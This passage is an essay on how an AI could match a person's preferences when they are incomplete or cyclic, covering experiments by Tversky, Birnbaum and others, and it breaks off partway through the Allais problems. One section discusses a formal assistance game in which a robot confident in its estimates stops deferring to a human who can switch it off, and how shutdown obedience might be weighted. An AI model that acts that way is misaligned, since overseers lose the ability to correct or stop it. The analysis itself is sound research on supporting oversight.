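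About a quarter of participants made choices that fit some ordinal utility function throughout, and about a fifth made choices that fit expected utility. Roughly half of these people needed at least one tie. Indifference therefore explains some of the changes, but most people's choices didn't fit a single ranking even with ties. Practice helped more than allowing ties did. By the last round, 57.5% of participants chose in line with a strict ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first, although they had received no feedback. They may have been discovering preferences they already had or forming them as they went along. Avoidance was rare and didn't decline, and it occurred mainly when the lotteries were complicated or none was plainly better.

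### How common the gaps are

Estimates of how many people have options they can't compare depend heavily on the consequences of saying so. In experiments from the 1980s that Nielsen and Rigotti review, the experimenter chose for participants who said "I don't know", and about 10% of participants showed indecision. In a 2015 experiment by Cubitt and colleagues, people could say they were unsure without affecting their payment, and 87% did. The deferral and direct-report experiments gave estimates of 35% and 39%.

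How many comparisons are missing seems to depend on the kind of option. People said "don't know" to about 3% of simple money gambles, while those who could defer put off about one headset decision in six. This comparison is rough because the two methods differ, but headsets vary in brand, features and design, while the gambles varied only in how much they paid and when. Having more headsets to choose from didn't increase deferral. Even among gambles, participants tended to say they were indifferent between similar ones and to say "don't know" when the two were far apart. When Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the amounts or wrote them as awkward formulas, 76% of a new group said "don't know" at least once, though many of them may have lacked information rather than a preference.

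For small gambles, then, completeness is a good approximation, and an AI would seldom be wrong to assume it. But none of these experiments tested choices between careers or between political freedom and economic security. Such options differ in far more ways than two headsets do, and people get little practice choosing between them, so pairs that a person can't compare are probably more common among them.

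## Using a set of utility functions when some comparisons are missing

If a person can't compare some options, no single utility function represents her preferences, but several functions together might. The woman choosing between teaching and carpentry cares about helping students and about working with her hands, but she has no settled way of weighing one against the other. The function u₁ gives more weight to helping students, and u₂ gives more weight to working with her hands. Under the unanimity rule, she prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks it higher. If the functions rank the options in opposite orders, she has no preference between them.

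| Job | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A: teaching | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A with a raise | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| B: carpentry | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C: teaching carpentry | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Unanimity ranks only one pair of these jobs, putting A with the raise above A without it. Even with the raise, A doesn't rank above B, so the two functions reproduce her answers to the small-improvement test.

The rule also covers lotteries. Under both functions, a coin flip between A and B has an expected utility of 0.45 and C has a utility of 0.5. So she prefers C to the flip, even though she doesn't prefer C to A or to B.

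### From one function to a set

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern suggested in 1944 that a theory without completeness would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they didn't develop it. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms and looked for a single function that respects every preference a person does have. If she prefers one lottery to another, the function gives it a higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent, it gives them the same. (One of the theorems was false as first stated. In 1964 Aumann published a correction, which showed that it holds under a stronger continuity assumption.)

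Such a function loses information. The average of u₁ and u₂ gives 0.5 to A with the raise and 0.45 to both A and B, so it ranks A with the raise above both. She prefers A with the raise to A but not to B, and an AI that has only the average can't tell this.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a set of functions can keep all the information. They assume that her preferences are transitive, that she finds every lottery at least as good as itself, and that her preferences satisfy independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. This form of continuity requires that if she finds each lottery in a sequence p₁, p₂, … at least as good as its counterpart in q₁, q₂, …, and the sequences approach p and q, then she finds p at least as good as q.

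When there are finitely many outcomes, or when the outcomes form a compact set such as all sums of money from $0 to $100, her preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q ⇔ E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U.

A person strictly prefers lottery p to lottery q if every utility function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility as q, and at least one gives it a higher expected utility. When the set of outcomes is larger, it is harder to establish that such a set of functions exists. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that a weaker continuity condition is enough to guarantee one when the space of lotteries has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many.

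More than one set of utility functions can represent the same preferences. If u₁ and u₂ both rank one option above another, so does 2u₁ + u₂ + 7, so adding this function to the set leaves the preferences unchanged. The same is true of any combination of the functions with non-negative weights, plus any constant, and of any limit of such combinations. Dubra and colleagues showed that two sets represent the same preferences if and only if adding all such functions to each set produces the same larger set. If the set has only one function u, this reduces to the usual result that u is unique up to a·u + b.

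### Gaps in beliefs

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a version in which the set contains probability distributions instead of utility functions. A person prefers one bet to another when the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) uses the example of a coin whose chance of heads is known only to lie between 28% and 70%. A bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails then has an expected payoff between 2.28 and 2.7. A sure 2.35 falls within that range, so Bewley's rule doesn't rank the two.

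*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls these two cases indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. An AI could study the coin and narrow the range, but it can't discover a rate of exchange between students and craft that the woman doesn't have. Nau shows that when a person is indecisive in both ways, their preferences correspond to a set of expected utilities in which the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world. Only a stronger assumption guarantees that each member of the set separates into a probability distribution and a utility function.

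### The coin flip

Not everyone accepts that the woman should prefer C to the coin flip. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes that a person shouldn't prefer one lottery to another unless she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The woman doesn't prefer C to either job, so on this principle she shouldn't prefer it to a flip between them. In Lederman's example, a shopper has no preference between keeping her fruit and making either of two trades. One would gain her four apples and lose her two oranges, and the other would gain her four oranges and lose her two apples. A coin flip between the trades would gain her an apple and an orange on average, which she would like. But she will get the result of only one trade, and she doesn't prefer either result to what she has.

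Lederman proves that this principle conflicts with independence if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. Lederman also constructs a consistent theory in which the principle holds but independence fails.

I think there's a reasonable case on the other side.

Under both u₁ and u₂, giving up C for the flip means an equal chance of gaining 0.1 or losing 0.2. The functions differ only in which side of the coin brings the gain, so the woman can think the flip a bad bet without knowing which job she would regret. But someone with incomplete preferences might not share this view about risk. If she doesn't, no set of utility functions represents her preferences among lotteries, and an AI that used such a set would turn down the flip for a reason that isn't hers.

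### Choosing when nothing is best

Suppose an AI has to accept A, B or C on her behalf, and the raise is no longer available. Unanimity doesn't rank any of the three above another, so the AI needs a further rule. Troffaes compares several such rules for sets of probabilities, and most of them also apply to sets of utility functions.

One permissive rule is to choose any undominated option, meaning that she prefers no other available option to it. All three jobs qualify. Under this rule, an AI matches its principal if it picks only undominated options. This requirement is weak, because an AI that always maximizes u₁ and one that always maximizes u₂ both meet it, though the first would make her a teacher and the second a carpenter.

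A stricter rule is to choose something that is best under at least one function in the set. A is best under u₁ and B under u₂, but C is best under neither. Now add the weighted averages w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂. They give A a score of 0.3 + 0.3w, B a score of 0.6 − 0.3w, and C a score of 0.5, so C is best when w is between 1/3 and 2/3. By the uniqueness theorem, adding the averages leaves her preferences exactly as they were. Two sets can therefore represent the same preferences and still recommend different choices. (The largest set allowed by the theorem even contains constant functions, under which every option ties for best. Anyone using this rule has to leave those out, or it would permit A when the raise is available.)

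So under this rule, an AI matches her if it picks an option that scores highest on some function in her set, but her preferences between pairs don't determine which functions are in the set. The averages belong in it if she thinks any compromise between students and craft is reasonable, but not if she sees teaching and carpentry as rival callings and rejects compromises between them. Her choices when all three jobs are available could help to show whether the averages belong. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) gives separate axioms for the two rules in terms of what a person would choose from each set of options.

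The rules differ even when the averages are included. As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains for probabilities, an option can be undominated because different members of the set favor it over different rivals, while the stricter rule requires a single member that favors it over all of them. If C scored only 0.44 under both functions, neither A nor B would dominate it, but no average would make it the best option. The coin flip would score 0.45 under both functions, so it would dominate C if it were also available.

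A cautious AI might instead maximize the worst score. C's worst score is 0.5, while A and B both have 0.3, so it would pick C. But the zero point of each function is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every value of u₂ leaves her preferences the same but changes the worst scores to 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C, so the AI picks A. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* avoids this problem for money lotteries. For each function, it finds the guaranteed amount that is as good as the lottery, and it values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts.

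Sets of probabilities don't have this problem, because there is only one utility function. But the worst-case rule can still make an odd choice. From six bets on Troffaes's coin, it picks a guaranteed 2.35, even though some other bet is better on average for every chance of heads in the range. An AI that follows this rule usually has a definite answer, but to match the person it would have to know that she is cautious in just this way, and her incomplete preferences don't show that.

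Rules that permit several options can also leave a person worse off after a series of choices. Suppose the woman has A with the raise, and her AI can swap it for B. She prefers neither, so the rules permit the swap. The AI can then swap B for A without the raise, which the rules permit for the same reason. She ends up with a job she ranks below the one she started with. Each swap was also best under one of the functions, u₂ for the first and u₁ for the second. Philosophers use series like this in money-pump arguments, which aim to show that preferences with missing comparisons are irrational.

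The AI can prevent the loss if it remembers what it has given up and refuses anything worse than that, or if it compares whole plans before making the first swap. It could also always use the same function from the set. Then it would never lose the raise, but it would treat her as if she had a preference between every pair of jobs.

### Forcing people to compare

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies what happens when an AI learns from people who must rank all the options. In the paper's version of the assistance game, a robot learns about a human from a list of her choices and then has a proposal for her, which it can carry out. It can also do nothing or defer to her. If it defers, she either approves the proposal or switches the robot off and keeps the status quo.

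Suppose the robot thinks its proposal is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to her, where the status quo is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and deferring to her is worth 5, because she would reject the proposal if it were worth −6. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring is always optimal if the human makes no mistakes and the robot is uncertain about her utilities. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain, deferring is never optimal. A robot that is sure its proposal is worth 2 gains nothing by asking her, and loses 2 if she rejects it by accident. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept a single best estimate of her utilities never deferred.

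They then give the human two utility functions and make her choose an option every time, as people who rate chatbot answers usually must. In their model, she resolves conflicts between the functions by averaging them, with a weight that varies a little from one choice to the next. If her typical weight is ½, she picks A over B about half the time and often contradicts herself, but she never turns down the raise, because accepting it scores higher at every weight. A robot that assumes she has one utility function will conclude that she makes mistakes. If it is also certain of its estimate, it will stop deferring to her, even though her reasoning was sound. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that alignment based on forced comparisons is "flawed from the start", and that people should be able to answer that two options are incomparable.

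The argument is right that forced comparisons can cause harm, but how much depends on how certain the robot is. By the paper's own results, an uncertain robot may still defer to someone who makes mistakes, so better estimates of uncertainty might prevent much of the harm without a second utility function.

Allowing incomparability also restores less than Benavoli and colleagues suggest. With two utility functions, they show that deferring to a human who makes no mistakes is never dominated, which is weaker than being optimal. For example, suppose the human has C and would keep it if the robot asked about switching to A. Deferring then scores 0.5 on both functions, while acting scores 0.6 on one and 0.3 on the other, so neither dominates. Benavoli and colleagues add a separate rule that the robot takes no action in such cases.

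Even the weaker result seems to fail if the robot compares expected scores, as it does in the game with one function. Suppose the robot thinks its proposal is equally likely to change her two scores by +4 and −2 or by −2 and +4, the same numbers as in Lederman's fruit trades. She would reject the proposal either way, so deferring gains nothing. Acting without asking raises each score by 1 on average, so it dominates deferring.

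### When one value has absolute priority

The same paper argues that some preferences need more than a set of ordinary utility functions. For example, a robot should shut down when told to, however useful its current task is. A designer could add a bonus for obeying to the robot's utility function. But if the bonus is 100 and each completed task is worth 1, the robot will disobey whenever that lets it complete at least 101 more tasks. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed, and an infinite bonus makes the differences between tasks irrelevant, so the robot has no reason to do its work well.

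Benavoli and colleagues propose lexical priority instead. The robot compares options by obedience first and by usefulness only if they tie on obedience, as a dictionary orders two words by their second letters only when their first letters match.

Such preferences can be complete, but they violate continuity. Obeying and working well is better than obeying and working badly, which is better than disobeying. A lottery between the best and worst of these outcomes is worse than obeying and working badly, however small the chance of the worst, because it is worse on obedience. As that chance shrinks to zero, the lottery approaches obeying and working well, so the continuity condition of Dubra and colleagues would make obeying and working badly at least as good as obeying and working well, contradicting the ranking. Neither one utility function nor a set of them can therefore represent these preferences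 by expected utility. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (Aryal, 2025) also shows that a standard representation with several utility functions is impossible for a case of lexical preferences.

Giving one goal absolute priority can make a robot disregard its other goals when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive out for coffee, since any drive could kill someone. They think shutdown is easier, because the command is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects. Yet almost anything a robot does could slightly change the chance that it receives and obeys a later command. Its options would then rarely tie exactly on obedience, so usefulness would hardly ever affect its choice. A finite bonus for obedience would also be enough if there were a limit on how much the robot could gain by disobeying.

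Lexical priority for shutdown is a safety requirement, and the paper offers no evidence that people's own preferences are lexically ordered. Most people accept a small risk of death to save time on a journey, which suggests that they don't give even their own lives absolute priority.

### Optimizers and hard choices

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) argues that current AI agents can't recognize incomparable options because their designers build them to optimize. Many agents combine their objectives into one score, as the planner in a self-driving car does with safety, comfort and progress, so any two options are either ranked or tied.

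Other agents list every option that no alternative beats on all objectives. Wang points out that such a list doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both be on it, because each does better on one objective. The list also doesn't distinguish incomparability from indifference. A bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges would both be on it, whether a person was indifferent between them or unable to compare them.

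Wang proposes a remedy that applies the unanimity rule within an agent. The agent could contain several scoring functions, each with a different but acceptable set of weights, and treat a choice as hard when the functions favor different options. An agent made of optimizers could therefore still register incomparability. It would also handle the cake example correctly, since no acceptable weighting favors cake. There is some evidence that software can learn such functions. A program by Benavoli and colleagues recovered two utility functions from 100 simulated choices in which the chooser could keep more than one option.

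Wang doubts that real people could supply the data, because few can reliably tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants seemed able to tell indifference from not knowing, but it is harder to rule out uncertainty as the reason a comparison is missing. An agent's scoring functions may conflict because it hasn't yet learned the principal's preference, in which case asking her helps. But they may also conflict because she has no preference, so she may have nothing to report when asked.

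Wang argues that even an agent that recognizes a hard choice can't resolve it as a person can, because the agent would have to change its own objectives, while a person can deliberate until she forms a preference. This is less of a problem for an AI that serves a principal, since the principal is the one who needs to form the preference. When there is time, the AI can leave the choice to her. A self-driving car often has no time, and Wang accepts that handing every hard choice to the driver would be dangerous. The car then has to pick among undominated options using a rule that the driver's preferences don't supply.

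## Testing whether preferences run in cycles

A set of utility functions can represent someone who can't compare some options, but not someone whose preferences run in a cycle. If every function in the set ranks x above y and y above z, every function also ranks x above z, so the unanimity rule can't produce a cycle.

A philosopher invented Maurice, who prefers home to Rome, Rome to the mountains and the mountains to home. Real people also give answers that form cycles, but randomness in their choices can be enough to cause this. Psychologists and economists have argued for more than fifty years about whether random variation explains all the cycles.

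### Five gambles

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) starts from a rule that sensible people might follow. An employer cares most about intelligence but doesn't trust small differences in test scores. If two applicants score within three points, she takes the more experienced one. Otherwise she takes the higher scorer. Suppose three applicants score 120, 122 and 124, and those with lower scores have more experience than those with higher scores. She prefers 120 to 122 and 122 to 124, but 124 to 120.

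Tversky built five gambles on which the same rule would produce a cycle:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave a gamble's prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighboring chances were hard to tell apart. Someone who ignores small differences in chance will take the bigger prize when choosing between neighboring gambles. But the difference in chance between a and e is obvious, so she will take e, which has the better chance.

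Tversky selected eight of the 18 Harvard students who came to a preliminary session, keeping those who usually took the bigger prize between neighboring gambles but preferred e to a. Over the next five weeks they chose between each pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. For six of the eight, the majority choices formed cycles, all in the predicted direction. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, d over e 85%, and e over a 85%. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

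A second experiment used hypothetical college applicants, described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky kept 15 of 36 students and adjusted the profiles to match how large a difference each student seemed to ignore. About 31% of their triples were cyclic, compared with the 20% he would have expected from transitive preferences and noise. One student said "I must have made a mistake somewhere" when he was shown his own cycles, but when he heard the rule, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

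A person's preferences can form a cycle even if they consider every attribute of the options. Suppose they compare two options one attribute at a time, decide how much each difference matters, and add up the results. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this method guarantees transitive preferences only if the importance of each difference is proportional to its size. With two attributes, it guarantees them only if the same curve converts differences into importance for both, apart from a change of units.

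His gambles can illustrate this. Each step down the table lowers the prize by 25 cents and raises the chance of winning by 1/24. Suppose a person values a k-step difference in prize at k and a k-step difference in chance at 0.4k². The gamble with the bigger prize then comes out ahead by 0.6 when the two are one step apart and by 0.4 at two steps, but behind by 0.6 at three steps and by 2.4 at four. She therefore prefers a to b, b to d, and d to a, even though she takes every difference into account.

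### What counts as a cycle when answers vary

Tversky treated x as preferred to y if a person chose x over y more than half of the time. P(xy) is the fraction of the time the person chooses x over y. His test, called weak stochastic transitivity, requires P(xz) to be at least 1/2 whenever P(xy) and P(yz) are both at least 1/2.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, explain what is wrong with this test through a story about a student called Jim. He meets his advisor three times a week and each time offers her a choice between two of three places: the alumni center (A), the library (B) or the coffee shop (C). She chooses A over B two-thirds of the time and B over C two-thirds of the time, but A over C only one-third of the time. Jim wonders whether she is rational, but she always picks the place closer to where she has just been teaching. Her ranking is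 A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Her preferences are transitive each day, but the majorities across days form a cycle. In an election, three voters with these rankings would produce the same cycle of majorities.

Regenwetter and colleagues prefer a test that lets a person's ranking change from one choice to the next. It requires that

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1,

which is known as the triangle inequality. The reasoning is that whenever someone ranks x above y and y above z, she must also rank x above z. If she does each of the first two 90% of the time, she does both at once at least 80% of the time, so P(xz) has to be at least 0.8. Another student, Bob, has an advisor whose rates are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. His majorities are in order, but no mixture of rankings could produce them.

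The triangle inequality also makes no allowance for error, so someone with one fixed ranking can fail it. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, points out that rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, which violate the inequality, could come from such a person making mistakes on 10% of the first two questions and 30% of the third. He also describes someone who passes both tests despite having cyclic preferences two-thirds of the time. This person prefers x to y, y to z and z to x a third of the time, has the opposite cycle another third, and ranks the options x, y, z for the rest.

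| Person | P(xy) | P(yz) | P(xz) | Majorities | P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's advisor | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | fail | 1 (passes) |
| Bob's advisor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | pass | 1.1 (fails) |
| Birnbaum's mixture of cycles | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | pass | 2/3 (passes) |

Someone whose preferences always form a cycle can still pass the test. If her cycle runs in each direction half the time, she chooses each option in a pair half the time, just as someone who is indifferent might.

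In Birnbaum's own method, the true-and-error model, researchers ask each question twice within a short session. They assume that a person's preferences stay the same during the session, so they treat a changed answer as an error. Changes between sessions may be real. If a person errs with probability e each time, her two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If 20% of her answers change, e is about 0.113. If she also chose x 75% of the time overall, she really preferred it about 82% of the time, because errors move the observed rate toward one half.

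Three questions asked twice have 64 possible combinations of answers. Birnbaum uses their frequencies to estimate an error rate for each question and a probability for each of the eight possible patterns of preference, two of which are cycles. He then sets the probability of both cycles to zero and checks whether the model fits significantly worse. Asking each question twice makes it easier to tell real cycles from errors. A person with one ranking is a single error away from giving a cyclic set of answers. If her error rate is 10% on each question, she gives that set about 8% of the time, but she gives it twice in a row only 0.7% of the time.

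The model depends heavily on the assumption about sessions, because it counts any change of mind between the two questions as an error. Birnbaum found that preferences seem to drift slowly. For 21 of his 22 participants, answers differed more between sessions that were further apart. This fits his assumption better than the one used in statistical tests of the triangle inequality, that people draw a new ranking for every question.

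### The argument over the evidence

Tversky calculated that five of his eight participants had statistically significant cycles. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in his test and found that only one participant's cycles were significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted over 600 citations of Tversky in the following decades and fewer than 25 of the correction. When they applied the triangle inequality to the same data, six participants' choice rates violated it. They called only one violation significant, although a second was borderline at p = 0.05.

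They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles in 2007 dollars, a new set of cash gambles with equal average payouts, and a new set with prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. One student significantly violated the inequality on both sets of cash gambles, and no one did on the non-cash prizes. That makes two significant results in 54 tests, about what chance would produce.

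In simulations, their test detected 77% of randomly chosen sets of choice rates that broke the inequality. But this figure doesn't cover people like the one in Birnbaum's example, whose preferences are often cyclic even though their choice rates never break the inequality.

In 2018 the economists Butler and Pogrebna tested gambles of a different kind. Each had three equally likely prizes in pounds, such as X = (15, 15, 3), Y = (10, 10, 10) and Z = (27, 5, 5). X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Birnbaum recounts that 100 people answered questions about 11 such triples twice. Some showed this cycle, but more showed the opposite one. On the four triples with the most cycles, 44% of preference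 patterns were one cycle or the other, according to the true-and-error model.

Birnbaum asked 22 students each question from those four triples 60 times, over 30 short sessions completed within two hours. Cycles now made up about 14% of the estimated preferences. Seven students had significant cycles at least some of the time, though for 20 of the 22 the most common pattern was transitive. One student followed the more-probable-winner rule almost throughout. Another mostly chose the safer gamble at first, then switched to the cycle late in the experiment and gave it without exception in the last eight sessions. That student's overall choice rates still satisfy the triangle inequality on all four triples.

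Two of the most consistent students always took the gamble with the smaller spread of prizes. This made their rankings transitive, but it also meant they always chose a sure $8 over a gamble that paid $10, $9 or $8.

When Birnbaum later gave the same triples to 220 students, who answered each question four times, the estimated share of cycles fell to 3%. Only eight students had a cycle as their most common pattern. The rate on the same gambles had gone from 44% to 14% to 3%. Part of the first drop was expected, because Birnbaum had picked the four triples for producing so many cycles. The second drop may reflect the length of the experiment, since some cycles in the 22-person study appeared only after many sessions, perhaps because people who answer hundreds of similar questions settle on a shortcut.

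In 2020 Ranyard, Montgomery and two colleagues returned to Tversky's gambles and fitted a simple version of his difference rule, in which the pull of the bigger prize changes at a constant rate as the gambles get further apart. A version of the rule that produces cycles fit six of Tversky's eight participants and four of the 18 in the 2011 replication. But transitive models also fit several of the same people, so a good fit was only weak evidence that their preferences ran in cycles.

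Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, therefore compared the models directly, using data from Tversky's experiment and four replications. These involved 116 people, but 26 had been screened out and left no usable data. For 41 people, the best-supported model was one that implies majority cycles. Fifteen of them could still be like Jim's advisor, since the model's choice rates satisfy the triangle inequality. For the remaining 26 of the 41, the rates fail both tests. Changing rankings without errors can't produce such rates, nor can a single ranking with occasional errors, but changing rankings combined with errors might.

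The cycles were also predictable. In four of the studies, Ranyard and colleagues used a pretest or a separate set of choices to guess who would be cyclic. A model with majority cycles had strong support for 20 of the 29 people they picked out, and for only 5 of the 31 others for whom there were data. Random errors wouldn't recur in the same people like this. (The 2024 analysis also replaces the 1985 correction. With a more accurate test, three of Tversky's eight participants have significant majority cycles.)

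### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, tried to determine whether preferences run in cycles without choosing a model of noise. They extended the response-time method described earlier, which infers that someone prefers x to y if, for every time limit, she chooses x more often than y within that limit. The original method assumed that each option has a utility, so the strength of her preference is the difference u(x) − u(y). They replaced this difference with any number v(x, y) such that v(y, x) = −v(x, y), which allows preferences to run in cycles.

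The example of Jim's advisor shows why speed helps. On Wednesdays the library is next door and the alumni center is the furthest of the three places, so she should choose the library over the alumni center quickly. On the other two days the alumni center is closer than the library, but by a smaller margin, so she should take longer to choose it. Her fastest choices then go against her majority choice, so the method doesn't infer a preference between the two, and she no longer looks cyclic.

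Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two older experiments with gambles like Tversky's. In one, 60 people faced each of 20 pairs 48 times. In the other, 30 people in a brain scanner faced each of 10 pairs 20 times. One person in the scanner chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 65% of the time, and chose the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 90% of the time. But this person also chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one 60% of the time. The person's fast choices matched the majority choice on all three pairs, so the method counts this as a real cycle. Another participant had similar majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%, but the fast choices didn't match the majority on one pair, so the method left that case undecided.

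The method could establish every preference around a loop of options for only 21% of loops in the larger experiment and 54% in the smaller one. Half of the participants had cycles in at least 20% of those loops in the larger experiment, and in at least 9% in the smaller. In the typical cycle, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance to get the money back. Tversky predicted cycles in the opposite direction, so these cycles can't be explained entirely by people ignoring small differences in probability.

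Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can account for these cycles. Their result is much more general than earlier ones, but it still assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. There is a lot of evidence that this is true on average, but if someone sometimes glances at the prize, misses the probability and answers at once, the method will record her fast mistakes as preferences. All the choices in the smaller experiment, and half of those in the larger one, had a four-second limit.

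### Who has cycles, and over what

I think real cycles exist but are uncommon outside experiments built to produce them. One student Birnbaum tested gave the same cycle through eight sessions, and Ranyard and colleagues could predict some participants' cycles from other choices. Both results are hard to explain otherwise. But the share of people affected depends heavily on the experiment's design. It was about a third in the studies that used Tversky's gambles and in Birnbaum's long experiment, and a few percent in his short one. Most of the people affected also made transitive choices on many of the questions.

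The results also depend on the options. Almost all of this evidence comes from gambles in which each step trades a little of one attribute for a little of another. When Tversky showed new participants gambles with wider gaps in probability, the number who met his screening criterion fell from 13 of 36 to 6. The options in a cycle also tend to be close in value. For example, the average payouts of a and e differ by only 37 cents.

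The way the options are laid out seems to matter at least as much. Tversky suggested in 1969 that comparing options attribute by attribute encourages cycles, while judging each option as a whole prevents them. He contrasted political campaigns in which the candidates debate issue by issue with campaigns in which each candidate sets out all of their views in turn. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice*, published in July 2026, reports three experiments that support him, one of them a preregistered replication. It identified violations of transitivity using the stricter statistical method of Regenwetter and colleagues. People differed a great deal, but their preferences were transitive much more often when the display made it easy to take in each option as a whole.

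That finding may well apply outside the laboratory, because shops and comparison websites often line products up feature by feature. *Incomplete Information Consumer Choice* describes one way that cycles can arise there. Buyers give more weight to features that are listed for every product they are considering. Imagine three apartments, one listed with its size and rent, one with its size and location, and one with its location and rent. Each pair has only one listed feature in common. If the first is larger than the second, the second is better located than the third, and the third is cheaper than the first, a buyer who relies on the common feature will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

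The same research found that buyers fill in missing values in a way that favors the option that is better on the common feature. Some of these cycles may therefore come from people's beliefs rather than their tastes. The buyer assumes that the first apartment is in a decent area when she compares it with the second, and may assume something else when she compares it with the third. An AI could remove such a cycle by looking up the missing facts. Tversky's gambles have no missing facts, but the AI could describe each gamble as a whole before asking which one the person prefers.

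### What is left to match

If an AI's principal still has a cycle after all this, her preferences have no utility function, though whether she is irrational is a separate question. Her preferences can still be described by a function v(x, y) that is positive when she prefers x to y, negative when she prefers y to x, and zero when she is indifferent. An ordinary utility function is the special case in which v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). In that case, v(x, z) is always the sum of v(x, y) and v(y, z), so if she prefers x to y and y to z, she must also prefer x to z.

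For a finite set of options, such a function exists whenever a person's preferences are complete. The economist Wayne Shafer proved in 1974 that one also exists for continuous ranges of options if her preferences are continuous and strictly convex, which roughly means that she likes mixtures. Several theories of choice are special cases. In regret theory, for example, the value of choosing x depends on how much she would regret missing out on y.

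An AI that knows v can choose correctly between any two options, but among three or more there may be no best one. The person who valued k steps of prize at k and k steps of chance at 0.4k² prefers the bigger prize when two gambles are one or two steps apart and the better chance when they are three or four steps apart. Each of Tversky's five gambles therefore beats two of the others and loses to two. Whichever one the AI picks, she would prefer another, and choosing the gamble with the most wins doesn't help because all five are tied.

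The cycle is a problem only for choosing among the gambles in it. If she prefers a sure $10 to all five gambles, an AI that can get her the $10 should do so. It can also tell that she prefers any of the gambles to nothing.

Allowing lotteries over the options only partly helps. In a theory by the mathematician Peter Fishburn, v for two lotteries is the average of v over the pairs of outcomes they might produce. If Maurice's three preferences are equally strong, a lottery that gives him a one-third chance of each option ties with every option, and he prefers nothing to it. But he will prefer another option to whichever one the lottery picks. If it sends him to Rome, for example, he would rather stay at home.

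An AI could also go through the options in pairs, keeping the one Maurice prefers each time. If it starts with home and Rome, it keeps home, then replaces it with the mountains. If it starts with Rome and the mountains, it keeps Rome, then replaces it with home. If it starts with the mountains and home, it keeps the mountains, then replaces them with Rome. Each choice matches his preferences, but he always ends up with the option the AI left until last.

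## Testing expected utility with known probabilities: the Allais problems

If a person's preferences contain no gaps or cycles, an AI has at least a ranking to match. To have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, she must also satisfy independence, the condition that mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, doesn't change which she prefers. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two problems in which sensible people seem to violate this condition. Each consists of two choices between lotteries with known probabilities.

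### The common consequence problem

Allais used francs, but most people now meet the problem in dollars. The first choice is between

- $1 million for certain, and
- a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second is between

- an 11% chance of $1 million, and
- a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function allows both. The zero of the function is arbitrary, so we can set u(0) = 0. The first choice then requires

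u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.89u(1M), and so 0.11u(1M) > 0.10u(5M).

The second requires 0.10u(5M) > 0.11u(1M), which is the reverse.

To see why independence is the condition that fails, imagine that each lottery has 100 tickets:

| Option | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| First choice, riskier | $1M | $5M | $0 |
| Second choice, safer | $0 | $1M | $1M |
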